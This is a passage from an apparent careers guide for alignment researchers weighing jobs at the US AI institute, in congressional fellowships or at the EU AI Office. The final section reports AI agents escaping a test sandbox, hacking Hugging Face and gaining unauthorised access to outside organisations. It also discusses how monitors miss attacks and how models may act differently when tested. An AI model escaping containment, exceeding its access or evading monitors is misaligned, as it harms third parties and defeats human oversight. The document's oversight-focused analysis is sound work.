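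The method worked less well on other tasks, especially predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is closer to the problem of aligning a real assistant. A weak model may also make different mistakes than human supervisors would. Even so, the paper gave researchers a way to use existing models to study a future problem, and others soon built on it. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), for example, came out within six months.

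In an earlier paper, Burns and three colleagues looked for a model's knowledge in its internal activity instead of its answers. They found a pattern in that activity that tracked truth by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, without labeling which statements were correct. Such a method could help a government tester who suspects that a model's answers are dishonest.

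Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns four days into his tenure, partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says he was asked to resign after the White House realised where he had worked.

The Commerce Department gave a different account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The article at first stated that Burns would leave the institute, and a note now records the change. The department may have wanted to make clear that he had never properly started.

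These accounts can be reconciled. New officials often complete their paperwork in their first days at work, so Burns could have been the new director while still in the process of joining. The department also never explained why it wanted a different direction, so its statement does not contradict the press reports about his time at Anthropic.

Those reports are plausible because the administration and Anthropic were in an open dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The evidence is limited, since the accounts rely on anonymous sources and several may be based on the Post's report. But nobody in the government seems to have given another reason, and his time at Anthropic is the most likely explanation.

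Oddly, the White House apparently had to discover an employer that Burns had listed on LinkedIn. The Commerce Department, which hired him, must have known about it, and probably either did not expect the White House to object or did not ask. Applicants may therefore need more than the hiring agency's approval.

The case is weaker evidence about ordinary research posts. Directors are in practice visible political appointments, and the White House has much less reason to look into a research engineer's past. Christiano had worked for OpenAI and had attracted public controversy, yet he kept his job after the change of president. But if the institute quietly turned down researchers because of a past employer, the press would probably never report it.

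### Chris Fall's three months

The new director, Chris Fall, had much more government experience than Burns but much less experience with frontier AI. He had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

Fall took over shortly before the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for nearly three weeks in June 2026 on national security grounds. He reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do, and his office seems to have tested one of them days before Anthropic took it offline. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

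In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the Commerce Department took part but the institute did not. The institute's staff could do good technical work and still have no part in the decisions it was meant to inform.

Fall resigned later that month. Axios' *Scoop* quotes an unnamed Commerce official as saying the appointment had always been temporary. That fits poorly with the department's April announcement, which called him the "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership without mentioning a time limit. The administration gave no public reason for his departure.

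Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST at the end of June, took over as acting director of the institute while still running NIST. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November. AP also reported other departures from the institute but did not give names or numbers.

### The halt to published assessments

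Before Fall left, the administration had started to restrict what the institute told the public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website on the institute's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the institute. That month the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models.

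An executive order of 2 June suggests a motive. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber security agency to develop a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyber attacks. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of an assessment secret if it shows how well a model can break into computer systems. The case is much weaker for findings about a test's reliability, which help everyone who uses the test but few attackers.

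Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the institute publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies, and that the institute's reports had exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models. AP dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Budd had raised the matter two months earlier.

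The halt was not complete. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, and the institute had published an assessment of it by 21 July. The institute had also published an assessment of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May. The restriction may have applied mainly to American models, or the administration may have allowed exceptions for reports that compared Chinese models unfavourably with American ones. Neither explanation is certain, and AP wrote in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research altogether.

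Limits on publication matter a great deal to a researcher in a temporary post, who will need a public record of her work for her next job. She might be able to publish on test methods or foreign models, but she can't count on being allowed to publish anything about the leading American models.

### Closer to the White House

The institute took its present name in the autumn of 2026, though the exact date is unclear. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). NIST's *Super intelligence*, a topic page that dates from 2017, used the new term by 30 September, and news reports used the institute's new name by 12 October.

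The institute's new name could mislead researchers in the field, who usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. In the institute's name, the word covers AI systems in general, and the institute did not take on a new research subject when it was renamed.

The changes in management were more important. CNA, citing a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

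In November AP reported that institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the institute.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. This is a fair concern, because the government wants American companies to win a commercial race, and testers sometimes have to report that a company's product is dangerous. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and sidelines concerns such as privacy and civil rights.

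Others think the arrangement could give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. This view is also reasonable, because the institute's evaluations had little effect on the decision to block Anthropic's models, and even independent testing doesn't protect anyone if decision-makers ignore it.

The record up to November slightly favours the critics. The publication halt came after Kratsios and Cairncross had begun to help manage the institute, and Budd addressed his letter to them, which suggests he thought they could reverse it. The institute's appropriation had not risen. The institute also did not get an obvious place in the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other members Trump named in October were the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office and a senior Pentagon official.

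An informal reporting line can also leave staff unsure who their boss is, which a formal transfer would at least settle. If a White House official asks a researcher to soften a conclusion, for example, she may not know whether this is an instruction or a suggestion, or whether her supervisor at NIST can overrule it.

### Money and the bill to make the institute permanent

Congress gave the institute $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. The institute also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Spread over two years, the loan brings the institute's funds to about $15 million a year. The loan explains why AP puts the UK institute's budget at roughly eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times.

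The US institute, unlike the UK one, is short of money as well as people. Even $15 million is not much for testing frontier models. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that the US institute has around 30. If each costs $250,000 a year including benefits, staff take up $7.5 million, which is half of the money available and three-quarters of the regular appropriation. The rest has to cover computing, equipment and outside specialists.

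H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the institute into law and authorise $20 million a year for it. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, thinks the institute will eventually need closer to $100 million.

He did not get that sum into the bill. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much the institute would need. The committee's leading Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. Transformer attributes the outcome to a House rule that barred the committee from going above $20 million. Both explanations may be true, since a member has little reason to press for an uncertain sum that the rules do not allow.

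The bill would only authorise spending on the institute, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. If it provided the full $20 million, the institute would have only about $5 million a year more than it has with the loan, enough for perhaps 20 more people if it spent nothing extra on computing. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST.

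As far as is known, the bill has not advanced beyond the committee vote. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to start again. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to increase the institute's funding and support, which is encouraging but a little awkward, since the institute tests OpenAI's models, among others.

### What to check before accepting

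A candidate should find out the legal basis of both the institute and her own post. The Commerce Department created the institute at President Biden's direction and no law requires it to exist, so the administration can rename it, move it or close it without asking Congress. A bill, H.R. 9363, would make those changes harder. Her job security depends more on her type of appointment. If the institute closed, a permanent NIST employee might be able to move to another laboratory, but someone on a fixed-term contract might have to leave. A guest researcher's security depends mostly on her home employer.

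She should also ask how long her probation would last, whether earlier federal service counts towards it, and who would decide whether to keep her at the end. The new law would not help with this, because Congress can protect an institute without protecting individual staff. The best protection is a job to return to, and an academic should try to get a written promise of one before she moves. A researcher from a company should keep enough savings to cover several months without work.

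The institute's recent record is a better guide to whether she could publish than its general assurances are. She could ask to see her prospective team's last three publications, when they came out, and whether any dealt with an American model. She should also ask who approves publications and whether that person works at NIST or the White House. If the team has published nothing since June 2026, she should assume her own work will stay private too.

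The government's view of a past employer can change quickly. The administration blocked Anthropic's models in June 2026 and let them return within three weeks, and it also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A candidate's company may fall out of favour before her paperwork is complete. This is probably a small risk for a junior post. A candidate for a senior post should ask whether both the White House and the Commerce Department have approved her appointment, and should not resign or sell any shares until she has a clear answer.

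## Advising legislators through a technology fellowship

An alignment researcher who works for Congress normally arrives through a legislative fellowship and spends about a year helping the people who write laws about AI to understand it. The officials who keep reorganising the US institute have no control over her job, but she stops running experiments while she does it.

### Why Congress borrows its experts

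Congress used to employ more technical experts. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, committee chairs requested studies from the office, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office produced about 750 reports in 23 years. Congress closed it in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government, saving $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

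Congress has since replaced part of what it lost. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a technology assessment team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but does not consider it a full replacement.

Even a restored assessment office would leave a gap, because a long report doesn't much help someone who has to meet a lobbyist that afternoon. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, says that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. Companies readily offer suggestions. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it on AI. That is slightly more than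 the old office's inflation-adjusted budget, although Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year.

A fellow gives an office some independent advice at no cost to its budget. Kosar broadly welcomes the fellowships, but asks why Congress relies on outsiders when it could hire experts itself. Congress sets its own budget, but voters often think it has too many staff already, and few members want to argue with them.

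### The main schemes

TechCongress is a nonprofit that specialises in placing technologists in Congress. Its donors include the Packard Foundation, which gave it $450,000 in 2023 and again in 2026, according to the foundation's *TechCongress Foundation*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of its early money came from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

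The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the oldest of these fellowships since 1973. Scientific societies sponsor many of its congressional fellows, and the program has more than 30 partner societies, according to AAAS's *Program History*.

The terms below come mainly from TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) and an AAAS media release (2026). Horizon also has a junior level, open only to people going to think tanks.

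| | TechCongress | Horizon | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $96,750 a year for senior fellows | $130,000 for fellows; $190,000 or more for senior fellows | Varies with the sponsor |
| Length | 10 months, or 12 for senior fellows, plus a short optional extension | 12 months, with a possible second term | 12 months |
| Experience | 2–6 years; 8 or more for senior fellows | 3 years or a PhD; typically 12 years for senior fellows | A doctorate, or an engineering master's and work experience |
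| Recent class | 16 in 2026 | 35 in 2026, across all types of host | 148 in 2025, including 38 in Congress |
| Work on AI | 9 of the 15 placements listed | Mostly AI and biotechnology | 6 of the 38 in a special AI group |

Horizon pays much more than TechCongress, and adds $17,000 towards benefits. A researcher with 12 years' experience could earn about twice as much at Horizon for similar work. TechCongress knows what technical people can earn elsewhere, and offered $190,000 a year for a one-time AI Safety Fellowship in federal agencies. TechCongress accepts only US citizens and people eligible for a programme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children, which excludes many alignment researchers.

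TechCongress has placed more than 130 fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 before its 2026 class, according to one of its job advertisements. These totals are a poor measure of the supply of advisers on dangerous AI, because TechCongress fellows also work on subjects such as privacy and energy, and many Horizon fellows never work in Congress.

The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) began placing scientists in California's legislature in 2009, in a program modeled on the AAAS fellowships. Alberts (2025), who helped start the program, recalls that the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation provided a five-year matching grant of $3.5 million. The policy fellowship lasts a year and is mainly for people with doctorates. It could suit an alignment researcher well, since California regulates frontier developers and most of the leading American ones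 have their headquarters there. CCST also has a separate AI Science Residency.

Fellowships in the UK Parliament take much less time. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) hosts doctoral students for about three months, usually with funding from a research council, learned society or charity. Most fellows help write a short, impartial briefing for members of both houses. They see less political bargaining than fellows in Washington do, but they do not have to leave research to take part.

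### Getting in and finding an office

Applying to TechCongress takes two essays, a policy memo and two interviews. Reviewers first read the applications without names, so a researcher's reputation doesn't help at that stage. Horizon uses written questions, interviews and a short paid work test. Both have closed applications for 2027, and TechCongress will reopen them in summer 2027 for fellowships starting in January 2028.

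Successful applicants still have to find an office to host them. TechCongress fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and then interview with members' offices and committees. In 2026 those interviews ran through February and March, according to TechCongress. The program divides its fellows equally between the parties. Horizon trains its fellows part-time and online from January to March, so they can keep their old jobs for longer. It then introduces them to possible hosts and helps them prepare for interviews. TechCongress says that every fellow has found a placement, and Horizon puts its success rate at almost 100%.

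The choice of office matters more than the choice of fellowship. David Shorr, whom TechCongress engaged to evaluate its first three classes, found that committee assignments explained why seven of ten offices took a fellow. An alignment researcher should therefore ask which committees a legislator sits on and which AI bills they are likely to handle. Otherwise she could easily spend the year on data centres, an important subject that she knows little about.

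### Working on a bill and a hearing

B Cavello, a TechCongress fellow in Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021, worked on algorithmic accountability. In February 2022, Wyden and his allies introduced a new version of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to assess how their automated systems affect important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. Outsiders cannot tell which parts of the bill were Cavello's.

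A fellow starts by writing a briefing memo of a few pages that explains the problem, gives the evidence and recommends what the senator should do. For this bill, the memo would have to explain what an impact assessment can reveal about an automated system and what it would probably miss.

Staff then write down what the bill should do, and the Senate's legislative lawyers turn their instructions into legal text. Wagstaff (2026) shows an early page of another AI bill with the initials of the lawyers' office on it. The fellow's technical knowledge is particularly useful for checking definitions. Companies can escape the law with small software changes if it defines an automated system too narrowly, while too broad a definition may cover an ordinary spreadsheet.

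Companies and campaigners then ask for changes, and the fellow helps senior staff decide which requests are reasonable. For example, a company might say it cannot measure how its system treats different groups of people, and a fellow who has run such tests can tell whether that is true.

The sponsors also need support from other legislators, and the easiest way to get it is to ask for less. The Consumers LEARN AI Act, the bill in Wagstaff's slides, proposed a national strategy and a public campaign to teach people about AI, and it had a Democratic and a Republican sponsor. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have placed duties on companies, and its sponsors were Democrats. Neither bill became law in the Congress in which it was introduced. A fellow can tell the negotiators which concessions would make a bill technically useless, though she does not usually lead the negotiations herself.

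According to TechCongress' *Our Impact*, its fellows helped organise the 2023 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified. Before a hearing, staff suggest witnesses, read their written statements and prepare questions. Senators usually have only a few minutes each, so a good question is short and hard to evade. A witness can answer "Is your model safe?" with a speech, so an alignment researcher might instead suggest asking how often the model behaved differently when it could tell it was being tested, and whether the company published the result.

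For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) asked ten fellows which methods they had used to influence policy. Seven mentioned letters to agencies or companies, six mentioned hearings, and only two mentioned bills. Letters are much easier to learn to write than bills, and an office can send one without winning a vote. A researcher who joins a congressional office to write a law will probably write several letters instead.

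Fellows and their supervisors particularly valued meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, where a fellow could tell the office whether a technical claim was plausible. But one fellow credited their success more to being an activist than to being a technologist. Another worried about sounding too confident on subjects outside their field. Alignment researchers face a serious risk of this, because colleagues may assume that anyone who understands language models also understands copyright, computer chips and the labour market.

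### How many fellows have done alignment research

Nobody appears to have counted how many technical alignment researchers have advised legislators through these fellowships. The schemes describe fellows by profession or by the subjects they cover, and experience in "AI" can mean anything from designing an app to studying deception in models.

The available biographies suggest that few alignment researchers have advised legislators through these fellowships. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a researcher who studied how people use software, a chemical engineer who knew about semiconductors and AI model transparency, and a computer science doctoral candidate with a background in national security. The engineer's work on transparency may be the closest to alignment, although "transparency" often refers to what companies disclose rather than to what happens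 inside a model. One Horizon fellow in the Senate in 2023 had come straight from OpenAI, but most OpenAI employees do not do alignment research.

The fellows' work in Congress is a poor guide to their training. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists nine fellows whose duties include AI, among them Elizabeth Merrigan, who covers AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz, and Jeremy Yu, who works on AI and energy for Representative Julie Fedorchak. None of the descriptions mentions alignment. Probably only a handful of fellows across all the schemes had published alignment research, so an office that wants an alignment researcher should recruit directly from research groups rather than wait for one to apply.

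### Where fellows go afterwards

Most technology fellows seem to stay in policy. TechCongress says about a third of its fellows remain in government, a third go to think tanks or other civil society groups, and a third go to industry, usually in jobs that involve policy. None of these categories obviously includes people who return to full-time research. By the end of 2025, 35 TechCongress alumni had taken permanent jobs on congressional staff, about a quarter of everyone the program had placed.

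Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Founders Pledge put the figure at 100% in an earlier review, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, but warned that it was too soon to judge the effect on fellows' careers. Fellows told the reviewers that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. Recent fellows may overestimate that influence, however, since many must have wanted a policy career when they applied.

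AAAS takes people from many sciences, and more of them may return to research. AAAS says it is "not uncommon" for alumni to return to academia. Physics Today's *Science fellows find policy a perfect fit* describes Laura Berzak Hopkins, a plasma physicist who worked in Congress and then took a research job at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Another fellow in the article intended to return to academia but had first taken a second fellowship, at a federal science agency.

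AAAS also publishes figures on its alumni that appear to come from a survey, including that 76% continued to advocate for a specific policy and 88% made lasting professional connections. It doesn't give a sample size or response rate for these figures, and neither do TechCongress and Horizon for theirs. This matters because alumni who still work in Washington are easier to find, and probably more willing to answer, than those who went back to a laboratory.

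For his evaluation, Shorr interviewed both fellows from 2016, three from 2017 and five of the six from 2018, along with seven supervisors. Half of the fellows were still in their posts, so he could not say much about their later careers. He states that he was not trying to judge performance or look for weaknesses.

An alignment researcher cannot tell from this how likely she is to return to research. The schemes choose people partly for their interest in policy and help them look for policy jobs. Few return to research, possibly because few wanted to rather than because research groups would not take them.

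### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that a group with strong views on AI was paying for staff in Congress. Open Philanthropy, which got most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first Horizon fellows. When the article appeared, Horizon fellows were working for three senators leading the Senate's work on AI, and for a fourth who had proposed licensing companies that build advanced models.

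The critics argued that Open Philanthropy cared most about catastrophic risks, so its money would draw Congress's attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also feared that licensing would protect the few companies able to afford it.

The other objection was about conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of an ethics office in Congress, wanted full disclosure of "where these folks are coming from".

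Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the fellowship was not meant to advance particular policies and that Horizon did not test applicants' beliefs or send them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it played no active role in choosing or placing fellows. It also argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies most and so help smaller ones. The Senate offices that answered Politico said variously that their members made the decisions, that the fellow worked under supervision, or that the fellow did little work on AI.

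These answers are only partly convincing. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but that it also valued ideological diversity. A fellowship doesn't need to test people's beliefs if its reputation already attracts those who agree with it. However, Politico did not show that any fellow had changed a bill against a senator's wishes. Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the findings in Fortune, called the influence covert. The fellows' funding was less public than their jobs, but Politico had found many of them on Horizon's own website.

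Horizon's funding is still hard to trace. Zwetsloot would not tell Politico how much of it came from Open Philanthropy. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. For 2024 it lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations manage money for other donors, so these entries do not show who originally gave it.

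Other schemes have a similar problem. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the funding for AAAS's AI fellows, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. The commercial interest is more direct here than in Horizon's case, because these companies build AI systems or sell the chips for them. The schemes are also not fully independent of one another. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS.

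Neither chamber of Congress appears to have changed its disclosure rules for fellows in response. TechCongress requires each fellow to sign a statement that she has no conflict of interest. House and Senate ethics rules apply to her as they do to regular staff, and she may also have to disclose her finances. These rules would catch a researcher who still held shares in OpenAI, but the critics were worried about the funder's interests, and the rules deal mainly with the fellow's own.

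The criticism has continued. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that a Horizon fellow worked in Senator Jim Banks's office while it prepared a bill on AI chip exports, but does not establish what part the fellow played.

Stretton's rule would probably end most AI fellowships, because most people who give money to improve AI policy have a view about it. Skaggs's proposal would disrupt them much less. An office could publish each fellow's name, subjects and original funders, so that lobbyists and reporters could take these into account. An alignment researcher can protect herself by telling her supervisor at the start who pays her and what that funder wants, especially if she agrees with the funder.

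### Too short, too junior and no time for research

A TechCongress fellow who serves from January to October spends the first weeks on orientation and interviews, leaving seven or eight months in an office. One fellow told Shorr that at first they had probably made more work for their colleagues than they saved. Most fellows were taking on real responsibility within two months, but bills take much longer than a fellowship. Wyden first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, two years before Cavello arrived, and it has still not become law. When a fellow leaves before work on a bill is finished, the office loses the person who understood its technical choices. Horizon's option of a second term reduces this problem.

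Fellows also have little authority. According to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, an early-career fellow reports to a senior staff member. That person may have a political reason to ignore good technical advice. Some offices are also badly run. One fellow described success in such an office as doing something impressive "that the boss gets credit for", while colleagues competed to do the same. A researcher who has led a team may find this harder to bear than a recent graduate would. She could ask her future supervisor how often the previous fellow spoke to the legislator.

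None of the Washington fellowships appears to set aside time for research. The placements are full-time, the host office decides what the fellow does, and TechCongress does not allow remote work. TechCongress offers up to $2,000 for professional development, which can pay for a course or a conference but would not buy much computing for experiments. A fellow who wants to keep a project going would have to work on it in the evenings, with co-authors who can continue alone when a hearing is coming up.

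## Joining a regulator or a state agency

The UK institute can ask a company for access to a model, but the company can refuse. Some regulators can demand information and penalise a company that withholds it, so an alignment researcher who joins one may get answers that the institute could not. But she has to work to legal deadlines and explain her reasoning in a form that lawyers can defend, which leaves less time for experiments.

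### What the European AI Office can demand

The European AI Office has much stronger powers than the American state agencies. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). Those rules have applied to companies since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

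Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* how the Office's powers build on one another. The Office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can then order the company to reduce a risk or, in the most serious cases, to take the model off the European market. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

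Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for ignoring a request for information, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3%, which matches Article 101 of the Act.

An evaluator at the Office could in principle see more of a model than a counterpart in London. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and access to the infrastructure that runs it, up to everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logging, so that the company does not learn which tests the evaluators ran.

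The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the Office's first choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. As of the start of December 2026, the Office does not appear to have announced a compulsory evaluation of any model, so it is too early to know how well the access works.

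### The Office's technical staff

The Office grew more slowly than the Commission had planned. In May 2024 the Commission said the Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, apparently from September 2025, reported just over 125 staff and plans for another 35 by the end of that year.

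In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for July. Some people may have left, or the two counts may cover different staff.

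Nobody seems to have counted the alignment researchers in the unit, but the emphasis on cyber security suggests they are a minority. The Office has still recruited some well-qualified people. Transformer names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, as the safety unit's first member. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two people moved from the Office to the UK institute in 2025.

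### Getting a job in Brussels

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited people to express interest in about 40 enforcement posts for 2027. The call, which closed on 8 September 2026, covered lawyers, paralegals, operations staff and technology specialists. The specialists the Office wanted included people with experience of alignment, interpretability, red-teaming or the risk of losing control of AI systems.

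A technology specialist may build and run model evaluations, investigate possible breaches of the Act, follow developments in AI, or deal with companies and other governments. Only the evaluations clearly involve experiments. The same job title can therefore cover a research post, if the specialist mainly runs evaluations, or an advisory post, if they mainly work on investigations. Applicants should ask which work they would mainly do.

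The contracts initially last one year and can be extended to a total of six. The Commission also reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on its budget. These terms are a weak offer for a researcher who would have to move a family to Brussels.

Applicants must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of another. Most American and British researchers are therefore ineligible, as are EU citizens who speak only English. Transformer also reports political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. In a vacancy notice, the European Commission (2025) lists 15 countries, apparently ones with too few nationals on its staff, but states that it selects on merit and reserves no posts for any nationality.

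According to Transformer, the Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000. The top of that range is roughly what the UK institute pays a typical recruit to its Model Transparency team. Low taxes on EU staff narrow the gap but do little to help the Office compete with AI companies.

Slow hiring may put off more candidates than the pay does. The European Commission first advertised for technology specialists in March 2024 and was still recruiting from that call in December, according to its *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. About 20 months later, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

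The Commission now keeps a database of interested people and consults it whenever a post opens, which should save some time. Candidates still have to pass a multiple-choice test before taking a job, and passing it does not guarantee an offer. A researcher should register early and keep her current job until she has a signed contract.

### From a safety document to a request for information

In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies told the European Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also disclosed documents voluntarily. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*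 (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the EU AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information.

These were probably among the first requests the Office sent. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported on them by the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Office has not published the requests, but enough is known about them to show how a specialist could handle the OpenAI case.

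The specialist would start by separating the claims in the company's document from the evidence for them. Suppose the company says it tests models in an isolated environment. Stan reports that the agent reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. Good evidence of isolation would therefore include a list of all the software that connects the environment to the outside, and the results of attempts to break out through it. If the document contains only a network diagram, she should suspect that nobody tested the isolation against a model this capable.

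She would then look for things that should have happened but do not appear in the document. For example, a monitor or staff member should have noticed the agent at some point. If the company doesn't give the time of the first alarm, she can't tell whether the monitor missed the attack or people ignored its warnings. The company would need a better monitor in the first case and better supervision in the second.

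The specialist then turns these gaps into questions. According to Mondaq, a request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines. Lawyers can handle most of that, while she decides what to ask for. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the first requests covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the response to those evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. As well as descriptions, the specialist should ask for records, such as every alert from the days of the incident, with its time and the action staff took.

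The specialist may need some statistics to judge the answer. Suppose the company replies that its monitor caught 49 of 50 attacks that staff had planted, a rate of 98%. With so few attacks, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. Even if it is 98%, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one past the monitor. The specialist would also want to know how hard the planted attacks were to catch. If the company can't answer these questions, she has good grounds to recommend that the Office run its own evaluation.

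If the Commission concludes that a company broke the rules and is considering a fine, it sends its preliminary findings and gives the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The specialist may then have to defend her analysis against engineers who know the system much better than she does. In urgent cases the Commission can order temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

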